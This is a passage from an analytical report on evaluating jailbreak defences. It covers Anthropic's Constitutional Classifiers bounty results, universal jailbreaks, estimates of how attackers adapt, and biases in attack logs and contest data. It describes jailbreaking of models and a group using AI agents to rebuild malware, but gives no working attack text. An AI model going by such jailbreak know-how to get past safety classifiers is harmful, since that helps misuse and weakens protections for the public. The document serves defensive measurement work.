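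Sharma and colleagues then trained a less restrictive version to block information about chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a set of generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

The 86% depends heavily on the choice of attacks. When the team replayed a sample of prompts from the bounty against a model with ordinary safety training and no classifiers, only about 14% succeeded. The bounty's participants had written those prompts to get past the classifiers, sometimes by changing the question so much that the answer was no longer useful. The generated set contained only attacks that had already worked against a model without safety training. The questions and grading also differed, so neither figure is a general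 success rate for attacks on a model without classifiers.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had added cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more effort. The company's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, the same as the total number of participants, so the total may leave out people who failed that level.

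Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the system. Even so, the public test found a single method that got every question answered, which no method in the generated set had done.

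The average success rate of attacks on a safeguard like this is a poor guide to the worst case. Attackers got little from most of the 300,000 chats, but anyone with the universal jailbreak could have gotten most of the forbidden answers. If the jailbreak had spread before Anthropic could respond, the breach rate among people using it might have been close to 100%.

### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved the system in three stages. They first replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads both together. They then added a less compute-intensive classifier to decide which exchanges needed further checking. In the final version, a small detector does this first check by reading the main model's internal calculations, which takes almost no extra compute.

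Outside testers attacked every version. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
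| One combined check | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version clearly needs less extra computation, about 1% by Anthropic's figures, down from 23.7%. Anthropic also says refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study. In the 2026 comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement came before the final redesign.

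The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker because it rests on a single find. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 finds on average. If finds occurred independently, there would be a 12% chance of one or none. The versions also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed.

The choice of testers also mattered. The bounty's participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. For the final version, they report no universal jailbreak after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. That is a good result against people like the bounty's participants, but the third version had also done well against them before the experts tried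 it.

### How fast the mix changes

To choose p, a defender needs to know how much of the old mix of attacks will survive. Two records from different periods give an upper limit. If attackers follow the old mix with probability p and otherwise do as they like, every family of attacks must keep at least p times its old share. Therefore

p ≤ the smallest value of (new share)/(old share) over all families.

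Suppose the email company's log changes from 70% email text, 20% attachments and 10% calendar invitations to 56%, 22% and 22%. The smallest ratio of new share to old is 56/70, so p can be at most 0.8. The true value could be lower, because a free attacker may also choose familiar attacks.

The data from Piet and colleagues allow a rough calculation of this kind. They trained a detector on the first month of jailbreaks and left it unchanged, and the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Treating the attacks it caught and the attacks it missed as two families gives a limit of 94.5/99.8, or about 0.95. The attacks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up when it was retrained every week on its own decisions. With a stricter cap on false alarms, weekly retraining cut the share missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%.

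These jailbreaks date from 2023, and the study assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to avoid it. It also left out attacks written by programs or spread over several messages. A limit of 0.95 is therefore probably too high for a company whose attackers can see that their messages no longer work.

Guru and colleagues found a faster change in a more dangerous group. They scored each banned account on factors including how much the model had helped it and how much harm the account could do. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, so the low-risk share fell from 66.5% to 43.9%. If these two groups are the families, p can be at most 43.9/66.5, or 0.66.

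But the most common techniques hardly changed over the same year, and the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves. A defender who sorted attacks by technique would probably get a higher limit from the same accounts. Guru and colleagues also say that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The email company's families should match the choices it has to make, so if it is dividing its time between email text, attachments and calendar invitations, it should measure changes in those three. Very narrow families can be misleading in a short log, because one rare trick that happens not to appear would reduce the limit to zero.

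Some attackers adapt much faster than the overall mix of attacks changes. Testers who found universal jailbreaks against the first version in the table above reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. The only universal jailbreak found against the second version took 100 hours. One suspected Russian espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. A monthly log may show gradual change among ordinary attackers when a determined attacker has already adapted.

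### Attackers who leave the record

When a company blocks an attacker, its log of what that attacker does often ends. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a banned influence operation that came back, and other groups that used several AI models. If an attacker returns under a new name, the company may count one person who changed methods as two people with fixed habits. Attackers who move to another company's model, or run an open model themselves, disappear from the log. Those who remain are disproportionately the ones who did not adapt, so estimates of p from the log will be too high.

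Successful attacks that go undetected cause the same error. In the earlier example, the company detected 90% of attacks through email text, 50% through attachments and 10% through calendar invitations. Suppose it introduces a new defence, and half of the attackers keep their old mix while the other half switch entirely to calendar invitations.

| | Email text | Attachments | Calendar invitations | Highest possible p |
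|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mix before | 35.7% | 18.4% | 45.9% | |
| True mix after | 17.9% | 9.2% | 73.0% | 0.50 |
| Log before | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | |
| Log after | 57.5% | 16.4% | 26.1% | 0.82 |

From the log, the company would conclude that up to 82% of attackers were still following the old mix, when the true limit is 50%. It would also log 39% fewer attacks, even if the real number had not changed, and might think the defence had scared people off. If it then used the 90-hour plan for p = 0.8, about 45% of attacks would succeed, compared with 37% if it gave each family equal time.

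Collecting more of the same data would not fix this, as with poker hands that end in a fold. The company would need a separate estimate of how many attacks it misses in each family. It could plant harmless test attacks and count how many its monitoring catches, although these might be easier to spot than real attacks.

A new defence can also push attackers elsewhere, as patrols seem to do with poachers, so the right comparison is between the logs from just before and just after a release.

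### Criminals and contestants

Contestants and criminals have different reasons to attack. Many competitions reward a large number of quick successes, while a thief may need only one and can wait months for it. Anthropic chose the participants in its first bounty partly for their ethical judgement. That is sensible when a test involves dangerous information, but it deliberately excludes the kind of people the system is meant to stop. The two groups can still overlap. One extortionist in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected ordinary software bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into.

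Some contest successes would be of little use to a criminal. Sharma and colleagues think the best reports in their bounty mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. Counting such reports as successes makes the system look weaker than it is. But participants could collect the reward once an answer had half the detail of an unrestricted one, so they had little reason to look for anything better, and this can make the system look stronger than it is.

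Contest attacks, like the results of an automated search, are better used to estimate the worst case than added to q. If the email company added them to q, it would spend hours on attacks that few of its real attackers use. It might also raise p because its model now seemed to cover more kinds of attack, even though the next inventive attacker would probably try something else.

Published threat reports need similar care, since companies choose which cases to publish. If five of ten published cases involved new methods, a reader might set p to 0.5, although routine attacks might outnumber new ones a hundred to one. In this example, the selection makes p too low, while attackers missing from the records usually make it too high. A company setting p has no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

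Collections that keep only successful attacks distort the breach rate too. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had each worked against at least one model in their competition. The replayed attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 8.5% and 0.5% for all the original attempts. An evaluator who used the successful attacks to represent ordinary attackers would overestimate the breach rate about fivefold for both models, but would still rank Claude Opus 4.5 as safer.

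No single AI company can see the whole population, because attackers combine models with other tools and may use different models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes. Companies can fill some of the gaps by sharing records. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks. This can reveal a method before it appears in the company's own logs, but only if the person who found it shares it or tries to sell it.
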